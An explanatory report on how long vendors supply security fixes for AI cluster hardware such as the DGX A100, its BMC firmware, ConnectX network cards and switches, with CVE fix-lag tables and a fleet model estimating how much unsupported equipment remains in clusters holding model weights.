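Neither the driver policy nor these support packages set a support period for GPU firmware, which has two parts. Firmware for the GPU System Processor gets fixes for as long as its driver branch does. Fixes for the video BIOS depend on how long NVIDIA maintains the DGX A100's firmware container.

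Old firmware can also stop an owner from installing a new driver. NVIDIA warns that R580's June 2026 update will not start certain Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, if their video BIOS is older than a particular version. The owner has to update the firmware first, which is easy while the server's maker still supplies the right version. If a future driver required newer firmware on the A100 after NVIDIA had stopped updating the DGX A100's container, the owner could be unable to install the fix even with a supported GPU and a current driver branch.

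## How long are server platforms supported, and do fixes slow as they age?

The DGX A100 will probably lose NVIDIA's support about a year before its owner plans to retire it. The GPUs may still have a supported driver at that point, but fixes for the BIOS and BMC come only in NVIDIA's firmware container, and NVIDIA's obligation to service the server depends on when the company stopped selling it.

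### NVIDIA's five-year rule

NVIDIA typically services its own systems for five years after end of sale, "unless noted otherwise". It reportedly took the last DGX A100 orders on 31 January 2024, so service should continue until about the end of January 2029. The owner in the example bought the server in January 2024 and wants to keep it until January 2030, so it would be without NVIDIA service for about the last year.

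The gap comes from buying late. A customer who bought a DGX A100 at launch in May 2020 and kept it for six years would have retired it in May 2026, with more than two and a half years of vendor service left. A customer planning to keep one for six years had to buy it by January 2023 to avoid a gap.

The end date is uncertain. NVIDIA's rule applies once it has "announced" the end of sale, without making clear whether the five years start with the announcement or with the last order. If they start with an announcement six months before the last order, service would end in mid-2028 and the owner's gap would be about a year and a half. Individual contracts can also differ, but NVIDIA sells no renewals that run past the final date.

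Until then, the DGX A100 is "supported", which NVIDIA defines to mean that it will patch or upgrade components with security vulnerabilities. The definition sets no deadline for these fixes.

NVIDIA generally maintains two firmware versions, the latest and the one before it. For the DGX A100 in early 2026, these were 26.2.1 and 25.5.4. Version 24.11.1, from about November 2024, therefore fell outside this practice after roughly 14 months.

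Updating firmware after a long delay can take several steps. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 22.5.5* warns that its BMC update needs a recent version of the firmware on a small security chip, so owners with older firmware had to install another container first. As NVIDIA drops support for older operating systems, more owners also have to upgrade theirs before updating. In June 2024, the container supported releases of DGX OS 5 and 6, NVIDIA's operating system for these servers. By May 2025, it supported DGX OS 6 and 7 but not 5, and in January 2026 NVIDIA also dropped Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.

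NVIDIA directs customers to its Enterprise Support Portal for updates, so an owner whose contract is about to end should download the last container while they still have access.

### Older DGX systems and other makers

Third-party lists of support dates can be unreliable. For example, they disagree about when support ended for NVIDIA's first DGX server, the DGX-1 from 2016, and its successor, the DGX-2. NVIDIA's *Version 23.06.3* documents a DGX-1 firmware release whose number points to June 2023, about seven years after launch, so any list that has DGX-1 firmware maintenance ending earlier is wrong. But the only fix in that release was for a BIOS installation error, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA was still repairing security flaws in the DGX-1, and it provides no evidence about the DGX-2. The end date in an owner's service contract is better evidence than any of the lists.

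NVIDIA's five-year rule covers only NVIDIA-branded systems, but other companies also built servers around the same A100 boards. The maker of each server supplies its BIOS and BMC firmware and decides when to stop updating them. Two servers with identical GPUs can therefore stop receiving platform fixes years apart.

Cisco, which also sells GPU servers, is a useful comparison because its general policy treats software fixes separately from service. The table applies Cisco's standard intervals to a server with the same last order date as the DGX A100. Cisco's notice for a particular server can set different dates.

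| Milestone | Cisco's standard intervals | NVIDIA's typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last order | January 2024 | January 2024 |
| Last shipment | April 2024 | No general interval |
| End of routine bug fixes | January 2025 | No separate date |
| End of security support | January 2027 | No separate date |
| End of service life | January 2029 | January 2029 |

Both companies would stop service in the same month. But if the example's owner had bought a server on Cisco's standard terms, the support gap would be three years instead of one, assuming NVIDIA keeps patching until service ends. NVIDIA's definition of "supported" suggests it will, although the company has not published a last date for DGX A100 security fixes.

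### Microcode for older processors

The DGX A100 uses second-generation AMD EPYC processors, code-named Rome, launched in August 2019. AMD was still supplying fixes for them more than six years later, in version 26.2.1 of the container.

AMD's response to a flaw called Sinkclose suggests that it supports server processors for longer than consumer ones. The flaw lets an attacker who already controls the operating system's kernel run code in a more privileged processor mode and install malware that survives reinstalling the operating system. When researchers disclosed it in August 2024, AMD prepared fixes for every EPYC generation, including the first, from 2017. It left out some consumer processors of similar age because they were outside its support window.

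Intel has also refused fixes for old processors. In April 2018, it stopped work on microcode fixes for Spectre in a group of processors that mostly dated from 2007 to 2011, including some Xeon server models. Spectre is a family of flaws that can leak data between programs. Intel's reasons included the difficulty of fixing those designs and customers' reports that most of the processors ran in closed systems.

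By January 2030, the DGX A100's processors will be more than ten years old, older than the first EPYC generation was in 2024. AMD may have stopped issuing fixes by then, but NVIDIA's support schedule will probably be the earlier limit. If AMD fixes a flaw in March 2029, NVIDIA will no longer have to add the fix to the DGX A100's BIOS. Linux can load some microcode at start-up without a new BIOS, so the owner might still get part of the protection, but other processor fixes require BIOS changes.

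### Have firmware releases slowed down?

A vendor can keep supporting a product but take longer and longer to fix it. The DGX A100 has a long enough record to check for this. The table lists its firmware containers since the start of 2021, based on NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Release Notes* (2023) and *DGX A100 System FW Update Container Overview*, and the notes for later versions. Exact dates come from package file names, so customers may have received some containers a few weeks later. Months marked "about" come from version numbers.

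| Version | Date | Months since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 20.12.3.3 | 5 February 2021 | n/a |
| 21.03.6 | 21 March 2021 | 1.4 |
| 21.05.7 | 19 May 2021 | 1.9 |
| 21.11.4 | 11 November 2021 | 5.8 |
| 22.5.5 | 18 May 2022 | 6.2 |
| 22.12.1 | 8 December 2022 | 6.7 |
| 23.06.3 | About June 2023 | About 6 |
| 23.09.1 | About September 2023 | About 3 |
| 23.12.1 | 22 November 2023 | About 2 |
| 24.6.1 | 4 June 2024 | 6.4 |
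| 24.11.1 | About November 2024 | About 5 |
| 25.5.4 | 19 May 2025 | About 6 |
| 26.2.1 | 14 January 2026 | 7.9 |

Container releases appear to have slowed. NVIDIA issued a new container every 4.2 months on average from February 2021 to November 2023, when it made the last release before sales ended. The four intervals since then averaged 6.4 months.

But much of the difference comes from a few quick releases. NVIDIA issued three containers in under four months in early 2021, when the server was new, and three more in about half a year in 2023. Between those two periods, starting with *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 21.11.4*, it released one about every six months, much as it did in 2024 and 2025. The latest interval, almost eight months, is the longest in the table. On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Release Notes* still listed 26.2.1 as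 the current version. If no other container came out by mid-September 2026, the interval after 26.2.1 is even longer.

BMC updates give stronger evidence of slowing than container releases do. A new container does not necessarily update every part, so counting containers can hide a gap in BMC updates. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 25.5.4* lists no BMC fixes and carries the same BMC firmware as 24.11.1. Owners therefore had no new BMC firmware for about 14 months, from November 2024 to January 2026, whereas the two previous BMC updates had come after about six and five months.

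Some parts have gone much longer without a change:

| Part | Firmware version in 26.2.1 | In use since at least |
|---|---|---|
| NVSwitch chips | 92.10.18.00.01 | March 2021 |
| BMC's security chip | 3.28 | March 2021 |
| GPU video BIOS, 40 GB model | 92.00.45.00.03 | November 2023 |
| GPU video BIOS, 80 GB model | 92.00.9E.00.16 | June 2024 |

This may be harmless. If nobody has found a flaw in the NVSwitch firmware since 2021, NVIDIA has had nothing to fix. But an owner can't tell from the version numbers alone whether nobody has found a flaw or NVIDIA has stopped looking.

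### Comparison with newer and similar machines

NVIDIA updates the firmware of its newer DGX H100 and H200 servers more often than that of the DGX A100. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* and *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* mention four releases for the newer servers: 25.10.1, 25.12.2, 26.03.2 and 26.07.2. These came out over about nine months, while the DGX A100 received one release.

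Age is only one possible reason for the difference. Newer products usually have more faults to fix, and some of the H100 releases may contain few security fixes. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists the same GPU file as the 26.07.2 guide, so the GPU part of the package did not change between those versions. The DGX A100 also had three releases in six months when it was about three years old, so NVIDIA may release firmware this often for every model and then slow down.

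Firmware updates for the DGX Station A100, an office workstation with the same kind of GPU, do not show a steady slowdown. NVIDIA lists versions 22.02.1, 23.03.1, 23.07.3, 24.1.1 and 25.1.1, and its *DGX Station A100 Firmware Update Container Release Notes* adds 25.10.1. If the version numbers reflect release months, the intervals between updates were 13, 4, 6, 12 and 9 months, with the longest first. The workstation has had fewer updates than the server since 2022.

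Comparing a single flaw across two models removes some of these differences. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25529* (2023) describes a flaw in the remote-screen feature of the DGX H100 and DGX A100 BMCs, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity. An attacker without a password could learn another user's session token by timing the server's replies, which could give them that user's access. The H100's fix came in BMC version 23.08.18, which suggests an August 2023 release. The A100's fix probably came in November, because NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 23.12.1* lists security improvements to the same feature.

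That would put the older server about three months behind. The remote-screen feature was a serious weak point on the A100 at the time. BeyondMachines' *Nvidia releases patches for DGX A100 system* describes two more flaws in the feature, rated 9.3 and 9.0, that an attacker could trigger over the network without logging in.

One flaw in two models is weak evidence. To separate the effect of age from that of NVIDIA's other priorities, researchers would have to compare fix delays for many shared flaws across several server generations, with each server at the same age. The DGX A100's record alone isn't enough, because the server grew older, went off sale and gained a successor within a few years.

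### How long known flaws wait for a fix

Fix lag is the time from a vulnerability's public disclosure to the vendor's release of a fix. It indicates how long an owner is exposed to a known flaw, which release intervals don't show. The year in a vulnerability's CVE number (its public identifier) is a poor guide to when it was disclosed, because organisations often reserve numbers long before they publish the details. CVE-2022-36763, for example, became public in January 2024, and NVIDIA fixed it five months later. Counting from 2022 would give a lag of about two years.

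The table covers twelve vulnerabilities from three containers, including those in NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 24.6.1*. It shows the time from the month of disclosure to the date of the package.

| Vulnerability | Affected code | Public since | Fixed in | Fix lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-23820 | AMD processor firmware | November 2023 | 24.6.1 | 7 |
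| CVE-2022-36763 | Shared BIOS source code | January 2024 | 24.6.1 | 5 |
| CVE-2023-20587 | AMD processor firmware | February 2024 | 24.6.1 | 4 |
| CVE-2023-52353 | Mbed TLS, an encryption library | January 2024 | 25.5.4 | 16 |
| CVE-2023-31315 (Sinkclose) | AMD processor | August 2024 | 25.5.4 | 9 |
| CVE-2024-9143 | OpenSSL, an encryption library | October 2024 | 25.5.4 | 7 |
| CVE-2024-21924 | AMD processor firmware | February 2025 | 25.5.4 | 3 |
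| CVE-2021-29462 | Library for finding network devices | April 2021 | 26.2.1 | 57 |
| CVE-2022-22822 | Expat, a library for reading XML files | January 2022 | 26.2.1 | 48 |
| CVE-2021-44906 | Small JavaScript library | March 2022 | 26.2.1 | 46 |
| CVE-2024-45491 | Expat | August 2024 | 26.2.1 | 17 |
| CVE-2024-56161 | AMD microcode signature check | February 2025 | 26.2.1 | 11 |

The five AMD flaws took between three and eleven months. The longest delays were all in BMC libraries that neither AMI nor NVIDIA wrote. Nine of the eleven BMC vulnerabilities that NVIDIA fixed in 26.2.1 had been public for nearly four years or longer. Seven of those nine were in Expat, whose developers had released corrected versions by early 2022.

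The difference probably comes from how companies learn about flaws. AMD usually prepares fixes with server makers before it publishes a flaw. When the developers of a small library fix a bug, AMI first has to notice that its BMC firmware contains the library, then update the firmware and send it to NVIDIA. A delay at any of these steps adds to the fix lag.

Even if the owner in the example had installed every container on the day it came out, the BMC would still have had the 2022 Expat flaws from January 2024 to January 2026, a third of the planned service life and all within the support period. A long fix lag does not always mean a serious risk, however. The danger here depends on whether an attacker could get the BMC to read a malicious XML file, which NVIDIA does not explain in its release notes.

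The median lag in the table rises from five months for container 24.6.1 to eight for 25.5.4 and 46 for 26.2.1. Version 23.12.1, which NVIDIA issued while the DGX A100 was still on sale, is strong evidence against the idea that NVIDIA slowed down after it stopped selling the server. That release fixed CVE-2017-5715, one of the original Spectre flaws, public since January 2018, and two BIOS flaws that researchers had described in 2014, six years before the server's launch. It also fixed two AMI flaws that had been public for only about four months. Very old flaws were in this server's firmware from the beginning, so the 2026 figures may reflect a late clean-up of the BMC more than a slower pace of fixes.

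The table includes only flaws that NVIDIA eventually fixed. It leaves out any that are still open in the DGX A100, so the true delays are longer. However, owners can sometimes get a fix without waiting for NVIDIA. AMD also offered its Sinkclose fix for EPYC as microcode that the operating system can load, so owners who kept Linux up to date may have been protected months before version 25.5.4. Owners have no similar way to get fixes for the BMC.

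### The lighttpd flaw

Vendors sometimes stop supporting a product before anyone notices that it has a flaw for which a fix was published long ago. This happened with a flaw in lighttpd, an open-source web server that many BMCs use for their administration pages.

In August 2018, lighttpd's developers fixed a memory error in version 1.4.51. A remote attacker could send a request with specially arranged headers to make the web server read memory that it should no longer have used. This could reveal where data is stored in memory, which would help another attack get past the common defence of placing data at random addresses. The flaw did not give an attacker control of the BMC on its own.

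The lighttpd developers published the corrected code without a CVE number. Firmware companies often search for CVE numbers to decide which libraries to update, and AMI missed the fix. It continued to supply BMC firmware with older versions of lighttpd, and server makers built their own releases on that firmware.

In April 2024, the firmware security company Binarly reported finding the old code in Intel and Lenovo servers. Intel launched one affected line, the M70KLP, after the 2018 fix, so those servers had the flaw from their first day in use. Some of Intel's affected firmware was as recent as February 2023. The flaw received its number, CVE-2018-25103, only in mid-2024.

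Intel and Lenovo declined to fix the affected models because they were out of support, which left owners of those servers with a permanently unpatched flaw. The corrected lighttpd code had been freely available for more than five years, but owners could not install it themselves because firmware updates for a BMC have to come from the server's maker.

After almost six years, the fix lag on these servers still has no end. Their owners could not have predicted this from the support dates, because nobody had told them about the flaw while the vendors were still obliged to act. The DGX A100's BMC also runs AMI firmware with many outside libraries. If researchers find a similar old flaw there in February 2029, NVIDIA will probably have no obligation to release another container, and the owner will have eleven months left before the planned retirement.

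## How long are network cards and switches supported?

Network cards follow a different support schedule from the rest of the server. NVIDIA plans to fix the host software for ConnectX-6 cards until October 2030. If the DGX A100 has these cards, those fixes would continue for nine months after the server's planned retirement. Fixes for the cards' firmware may stop about three years earlier than the host software fixes, but NVIDIA has not published a date.

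AI clusters send their most valuable data through these parts. In a large training job, servers constantly exchange gradients (the corrections to the weights that their GPUs calculate), and many jobs also send pieces of the weights across the network at every step. The cards can move data directly into and out of GPU memory as well as the host's memory. For example, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect Storage, a feature for loading data from storage, for the ConnectX-7. Hostile firmware on a card might therefore be able to read weights from the GPUs too, and send them out through the same card.

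### The 2022 notice for ConnectX-5 cards

NVIDIA announces a network product's end of life (EOL) in a brief notice. Its *EOL notice for Mellanox ConnectX-5 VPI host channel adapters* (2022) covers the cards one generation before the ConnectX-6 and a line of EDR switches, which run at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The switches are for InfiniBand, a type of fast network common in AI clusters.

| Milestone | What NVIDIA gives |
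|---|---|
| Notice | 18 April 2022 |
| Last order | 30 April 2023 |
| Last shipment | 31 October 2023 |
| "Last supported firmware version", ConnectX-5 | 16.32.1010 |
| Last security fix | No date |
| End of service | No date |

After the last-order date, NVIDIA may still provide emergency recovery or upgrades, but only on terms the customer negotiated before that date, so an owner who read the notice in May 2023 could no longer negotiate them.

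NVIDIA released firmware newer than the "last" versions in the firmware entry. It later listed ConnectX-5 version 16.35.2000 in the release notes for one of its switches. For the Switch-IB 2 chip in the EDR switches, the newest version in the 2022 notice is 15.2010.1202, while release notes from NVIDIA (2026) refer to 15.2010.5108. The notice also gives three different "last" versions for products with this chip. NVIDIA doesn't define "last", but it probably means the current version for each product when NVIDIA wrote the notice. An owner who took it literally would have stopped looking for updates too early.

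An old part can also be hidden inside a newer product. NVIDIA lists ConnectX-3 Pro firmware for the management module of its largest EDR switches. The ConnectX-3 Pro is a network card two generations older than the ConnectX-5. NVIDIA (2021) set May 2022 as the last order date for some chips of the ConnectX-3 generation, almost a year before the last order date for the switches. That notice doesn't give an end date for security support either.

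Resellers sometimes publish wrong end-of-service dates. *Mellanox ConnectX-6 MCX613106A-CCAT EOL Dates*, a page on a reseller's site, gives 30 June 2022 as the "End of Service Life" of one ConnectX-6 card. NVIDIA's notice lists that date only as the last shipment date. NVIDIA was still releasing firmware for ConnectX-6 cards in February 2026.

### End dates for host software

NVIDIA publishes end dates for DOCA, its software for network cards, including the drivers the host needs. The table below combines NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* (2026) with NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.9.1 (2024 LTS U1)*. Each card's last release is a long-term support (LTS) release with three years of bug and vulnerability fixes, so the end dates in the table are three years after that release.

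| Card | Last DOCA release | Vulnerability fixes end |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-4 | 2.9, October 2024 | October 2027 |
| ConnectX-4 Lx and ConnectX-5 | 3.6, October 2026 | October 2029 |
| ConnectX-6 | 4.3, planned for October 2027 | October 2030 |
| ConnectX-7 | Not announced | Not announced |

The last ConnectX-5 cards shipped in October 2023, so they will get six years of host software fixes, exactly enough for a six-year service life. Their buyers couldn't have known this when they ordered. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* (2026) gave an end date for the ConnectX-6 but none for the ConnectX-5. NVIDIA announced the ConnectX-5 date that summer in *Changes and New Features*, more than three years after it took the last orders.

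The ConnectX-6 date could still move. In April, NVIDIA planned to release DOCA 4.0 in October 2026, but it later postponed the release to January 2027. The ConnectX-6 date stayed at October 2027, and a short delay would only extend the card's support.

NVIDIA has released a DOCA LTS version every autumn since 2023, more often than it releases LTS branches of the GPU driver. The DGX A100's owner could cover the whole service life with two version changes, starting on DOCA 2.5 in January 2024 and moving to 3.2 by autumn 2026 and 4.3 by autumn 2028.

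However, the operating system can shorten this support. DOCA 4.0 will not support Linux kernels older than 5.14, which rules out Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 because it uses kernel 4.18. An owner who stayed on that system could upgrade only as far as DOCA 3.6, whose fixes end in October 2029, three months before the server retires.

### The firmware lists

A driver update doesn't fix flaws in a card's firmware. NVIDIA has a separate long-term support (LTS) scheme for firmware. Each autumn, it picks a set of network products and provides bug fixes and security patches for one firmware version of each for up to three years, though support may end sooner.

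NVIDIA has released updates for most of that time. It lists six updates to the 2023 branch from November 2023 to January 2026, with no more than about seven months between consecutive updates. In May 2026, when the branch was 31 months old, NVIDIA released another update on it for the BlueField-2, a network card with its own general-purpose processors.

A100 clusters are usually networked with original ConnectX-6 cards and Quantum switches that run at 200 Gb/s (HDR). Both products are in the 2023 list but not in the 2025 one.

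| Product | In 2023 list | In 2025 list | Newest LTS firmware by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-6, original | Yes | No | February 2026, on the 2024 branch |
| ConnectX-6 Dx, Lx and DE | Yes | Yes | February 2026, on the 2025 branch |
| ConnectX-7 | Yes | Yes | February 2026, on the 2025 branch |
| Quantum (HDR) switches | Yes | No | July 2025, on the 2024 branch |
| Quantum-2 switches | Yes | Yes | October 2025, on the 2025 branch |

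The names are easy to confuse, and an inventory that records only "ConnectX-6" isn't precise enough to find the right row. The firmware version helps, because it starts with 20 on the original card, 22 on the Dx and DE, and 26 on the Lx. The ConnectX-6 cards in a DGX A100 are normally the original version.

### Is the 2024 branch the last for A100 networks?

The entries missing from the lists suggest that the 2024 branch is the last for original ConnectX-6 cards and HDR Quantum switches. If so, and if NVIDIA maintains it for the full three years, firmware fixes will end around October 2027. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

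The card's release history supports this. NVIDIA started the 2025 branch in October 2025, but the firmware it released four months later for the original ConnectX-6 was still on the 2024 branch (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA also lists only the 2024 branch of DOCA among the host software it tested with the previous firmware release, from January 2026.

NVIDIA plans to support the ConnectX-6 in DOCA until October 2030. This is the strongest evidence against the card's firmware ending about three years earlier, because it would be odd to maintain a driver for that long after abandoning the firmware. But a DOCA date is weak evidence that new firmware will keep coming, because NVIDIA already seems to do something similar with the ConnectX-5. DOCA will support that card until 2029, although its firmware is in neither the 2023 nor the 2025 list.

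NVIDIA could also issue firmware outside the LTS lists. It released ConnectX-5 firmware after the version it had called the last, and it might do the same for the ConnectX-6 if researchers found a serious flaw. But the owner has no written commitment to this, so October 2027 is the safer date for planning. That is 27 months before the DGX A100 retires. NVIDIA's five-year service rule may give the owner some claim to fixes for the cards until January 2029, since they are part of the server, but the firmware container that NVIDIA maintains for the DGX A100 doesn't include their firmware.

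A DGX A100 with ConnectX-7 cards is in a better position. The current branch for those cards could run until October 2028, and NVIDIA will probably include them in later branches, since it has not announced an end to support even for their host software.

How long NVIDIA will support HDR switches is less clear. In June 2026, the newest firmware for their switch chip in NVIDIA's documentation was almost a year old, released on 8 July 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA also left the switch firmware unchanged in its January 2026 update to the 2023 branch, while updating the network cards. However, the 2025 list still includes MLNX-OS, the operating system of NVIDIA's managed InfiniBand switches, which NVIDIA updated in February 2026. If the new version still runs on HDR switches, their login and administration software could receive fixes until about October 2028. But MLNX-OS also runs on newer switches,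 so its inclusion in the list doesn't show that HDR switches will get these fixes.

An owner of both parts can ask NVIDIA until what date it will release fixes for newly found vulnerabilities in version 20 card firmware and version 27 switch firmware. A general answer about "ConnectX-6 support" could refer instead to the driver, or to the newer Dx, Lx and DE cards.

### Why fix lag is hard to measure here

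NVIDIA lists vulnerabilities by number for the DGX A100's firmware container, but its release notes for the network cards are much less specific. In the January 2026 notes for the original ConnectX-6, NVIDIA recommends the update for "important reliability improvements and security hardening enhancements" but doesn't identify any flaw. The same wording appears in that month's notes for the ConnectX-6 Lx (NVIDIA, 2026) and in the May notes for the BlueField-2.

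In January, NVIDIA listed only one bug fix for the original ConnectX-6. It concerns MCTP, a protocol for management messages between devices such as the BMC and the network card. The card could wrongly discard the state of one exchange when a message arrived by another route. NVIDIA doesn't indicate whether an attacker could exploit this, so owners can't judge how urgent the update is, and researchers can't tell from the notes whether NVIDIA fixes older cards more slowly. The safest response is to install every LTS update, but that means taking servers out of service to fix problems that may not affect them.

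### The Secure Boot certificate change

New card firmware can also depend on an update to the server. A network card contains a small program called an expansion ROM, which the BIOS runs before the operating system starts. Among other things, this program lets a server load its operating system over the network. When Secure Boot is on, the BIOS runs the program only if it has a valid signature from a certificate the server trusts.

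For many years, that certificate was one Microsoft issued in 2011. It was about to expire, so NVIDIA switched to a 2023 replacement. The January 2026 releases were the last with the 2011 signature, and releases since February have used only the 2023 certificate. NVIDIA told owners to update the trusted certificates in the BIOS and operating system before 27 June 2026. The change also applied to the 2023 and 2024 LTS branches, so owners could not avoid it by staying on an older branch.

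If a server doesn't trust the new certificate, Secure Boot can block the expansion ROM. The card may still work once the operating system is running, but a server that boots over the network may fail to start. This affects many clusters, because operators often boot hundreds of identical servers from one central copy of the operating system.

The fix usually comes from the server's maker in a BIOS update. Suppose the maker stopped supporting a server in 2025, and NVIDIA patches a serious flaw in its network card in 2027. The owner might be able to add the certificate by hand, if the BIOS allows it. Otherwise, the owner can either leave the flaw unpatched or turn off Secure Boot, which would make it easier for an attacker to tamper with the operating system. NVIDIA still supports the card, but the owner can't safely use the patch because the server's support ended first.

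The DGX A100 was still receiving BIOS updates in January 2026, so its owner had a supported way to make this change. NVIDIA probably won't be obliged to help with a similar change in 2029.

### Ethernet switches

Many AI clusters use Ethernet, either instead of InfiniBand or alongside it for storage and administration. Under its standard terms, Cisco supports an Ethernet switch's operating system for three years after end of sale, which gives owners a clearer date than NVIDIA's InfiniBand notices do. For switches that run Cumulus Linux, the end of support depends on NVIDIA's software releases.

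The table applies each set of terms to a switch with the same last order date as NVIDIA's EDR switches, April 2023.

| Terms | What sets the end of vulnerability fixes | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's standard terms | Three years after end of sale | April 2026 |
| NVIDIA's 2022 InfiniBand notice | Not stated | None |
| Cumulus Linux | End of the software cycle that was current when the maker announced the end of sale | Depends on the version |

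Under its *Hardware Support Policy*, NVIDIA supports Cumulus Linux only on switches in its hardware compatibility list. When a manufacturer announces that it will stop selling a switch, NVIDIA supports that model until the end of the extended support cycle for the current major version of Cumulus Linux. If the current version is 3.3.1, for example, support lasts until the end of the version 3 cycle.

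A few weeks can make a large difference under this rule. Suppose a manufacturer announces the end of sale of one switch in May, while version 5 is current, and of a similar switch in July, just after version 6 comes out. NVIDIA would support the July switch for the whole version 6 cycle, perhaps years after it stopped supporting the May switch. The owner can't tell from the manufacturer's notice alone when support for either switch will end. Late buyers lose some support here too, because the rule counts from the announcement and manufacturers often keep taking orders for months afterwards.

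NVIDIA can also remove a switch from the compatibility list while its manufacturer still sells it. NVIDIA then supports the switch until the end of the cycle for the software version that was current when it was removed. An owner of another company's switch therefore depends on the manufacturer for working hardware and on NVIDIA for software fixes. If NVIDIA's support ends first, the owner may be able to move the switch to SONiC.

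Buyers can use these rules to check a switch before buying it. A switch bought with the DGX A100 in January 2024 must stay on sale until at least January 2027 to get security fixes until January 2030 on Cisco's standard terms. The same check works for Arista and other makers, using the interval in each vendor's policy. A model that had already been on sale for several years in 2024 was a risky choice, even if it was cheaper and worked just as well.

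## How much unsupported equipment remains in clusters that hold model weights?

Probably only a few per cent of the GPUs in clusters that hold model weights have lost vendor support or will lose it before 2029. The share is likely to be higher for the clusters' switches, storage servers and management servers. These are estimates, because none of the public AI hardware datasets used below records whether a machine still gets security fixes.

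AI developers' disclosures help only a little. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That figure doesn't identify the chips, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as NVIDIA sold. SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus 1 datacentre (200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation), but these don't show whether anyone still patches the servers. Developers of open models often omit even the type of chip, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026.

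Some developers may not know how much unsupported equipment is in the clusters that hold their model weights. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Those companies have the records of purchase dates and support contracts.

### How much older hardware is still around

Three sources give a rough idea of how common the A100's generation (Ampere) still is. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips have been sold each quarter since 2022. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an investment firm, counts GPUs in clusters it tracks. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) covers the 500 fastest supercomputers submitted by their owners for ranking.

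| Source | A100 generation | Comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, sales from 2022 to October 2025 | 1.02 million GPUs | 9.5 million NVIDIA GPUs | 11% |
| Air Street Press, tracked clusters | 41,208 GPUs | 502,112 A100 and Hopper GPUs | 8% |
| TOP500, June 2026 | 62 systems | 276 systems with accelerators | 22% |

These are shares of older hardware, not unsupported hardware. NVIDIA still supports the A100's driver and the DGX A100, so most of these GPUs can still get fixes.

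Epoch's sales figures could overstate or understate the share of older chips. They don't account for retirements, which makes the share too high, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service. They also start in 2022, so they omit the A100s sold in 2020 and 2021 and the V100s sold before then, which are the GPUs most likely to be in unsupported servers.

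Air Street's share is probably too low, because companies announce their big new clusters and rarely publicise a few racks of old servers. The same bias affects a count by IFP, a US think tank, which found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips. A company on that list could also have thousands of A100s elsewhere.

TOP500's share probably overstates how much unsupported equipment AI companies have. The list counts systems rather than chips, so a small university machine counts as much as a huge one. It is also gaining few new machines. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). New chips are going to AI datacentres instead. Five large US companies held 71% of global AI computing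 power in late 2025, according to TOP500 in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). But the list also misses some old hardware, because slower machines drop off as the entry threshold rises.

### A simple fleet model

A simple model can turn purchase rates into an unsupported share. Suppose an owner's purchases grow by a factor g each year, every machine runs for L years, and the vendor supports it for S years from purchase. If S is less than L, then:

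unsupported share = (g^-S − g^-L) / (1 − g^-L)

The formula comes from counting the machines in service by age. If purchases grow by a factor of g each year, the group bought a years ago is smaller than today's by a factor of g^a. The numerator adds up the groups between S and L years old, and the denominator adds up every group still running. When purchases are constant (g = 1), the formula gives 0/0, but the unsupported share is (L − S)/L.

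The table uses a service life of six years.

| Growth in purchases per year | Five years' support | Four years' support | Three years' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 times | 4.8% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| 2 times | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| 2.5 times | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Growth shrinks the unsupported share of a fleet without removing any old machines. An owner who buys 1,000 servers in the first year and doubles purchases annually has 63,000 after six years. The 1,000 oldest are past their five years of support and make up 1.6% of the fleet. An owner who bought 1,000 every year would also have 1,000 unsupported servers, but they would make up 16.7% of a fleet of 6,000. An intruder would find the same number of unpatched servers in either fleet. The larger fleet may be at greater risk, because its models are more valuable to steal and its owner has less reason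 to pay attention to 1.6% of the machines.

The results also depend on whether g measures chips or computing power. By Epoch's estimates, NVIDIA sold about 1.3 million AI GPUs in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2024, nearly three times as many. Through late October 2025, it was selling them at a rate of about 4.4 million a year, 14% above 2024. The computing power sold still grew about 2.5 times, because each new GPU is much more powerful. Using growth in computing power would give a much smaller unsupported share, but firmware flaws affect machines, so the number of machines is the better measure for security.

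### What happens when growth slows

Suppose the owner who doubled purchases each year stops at 32,000 servers a year.

| Year | Bought that year | In service | Unsupported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 32,000 | 94,000 | 2,000 | 2.1% |
| 8 | 32,000 | 124,000 | 4,000 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 32,000 | 152,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 32,000 | 176,000 | 16,000 | 9.1% |
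| 11 | 32,000 | 192,000 | 32,000 | 16.7% |

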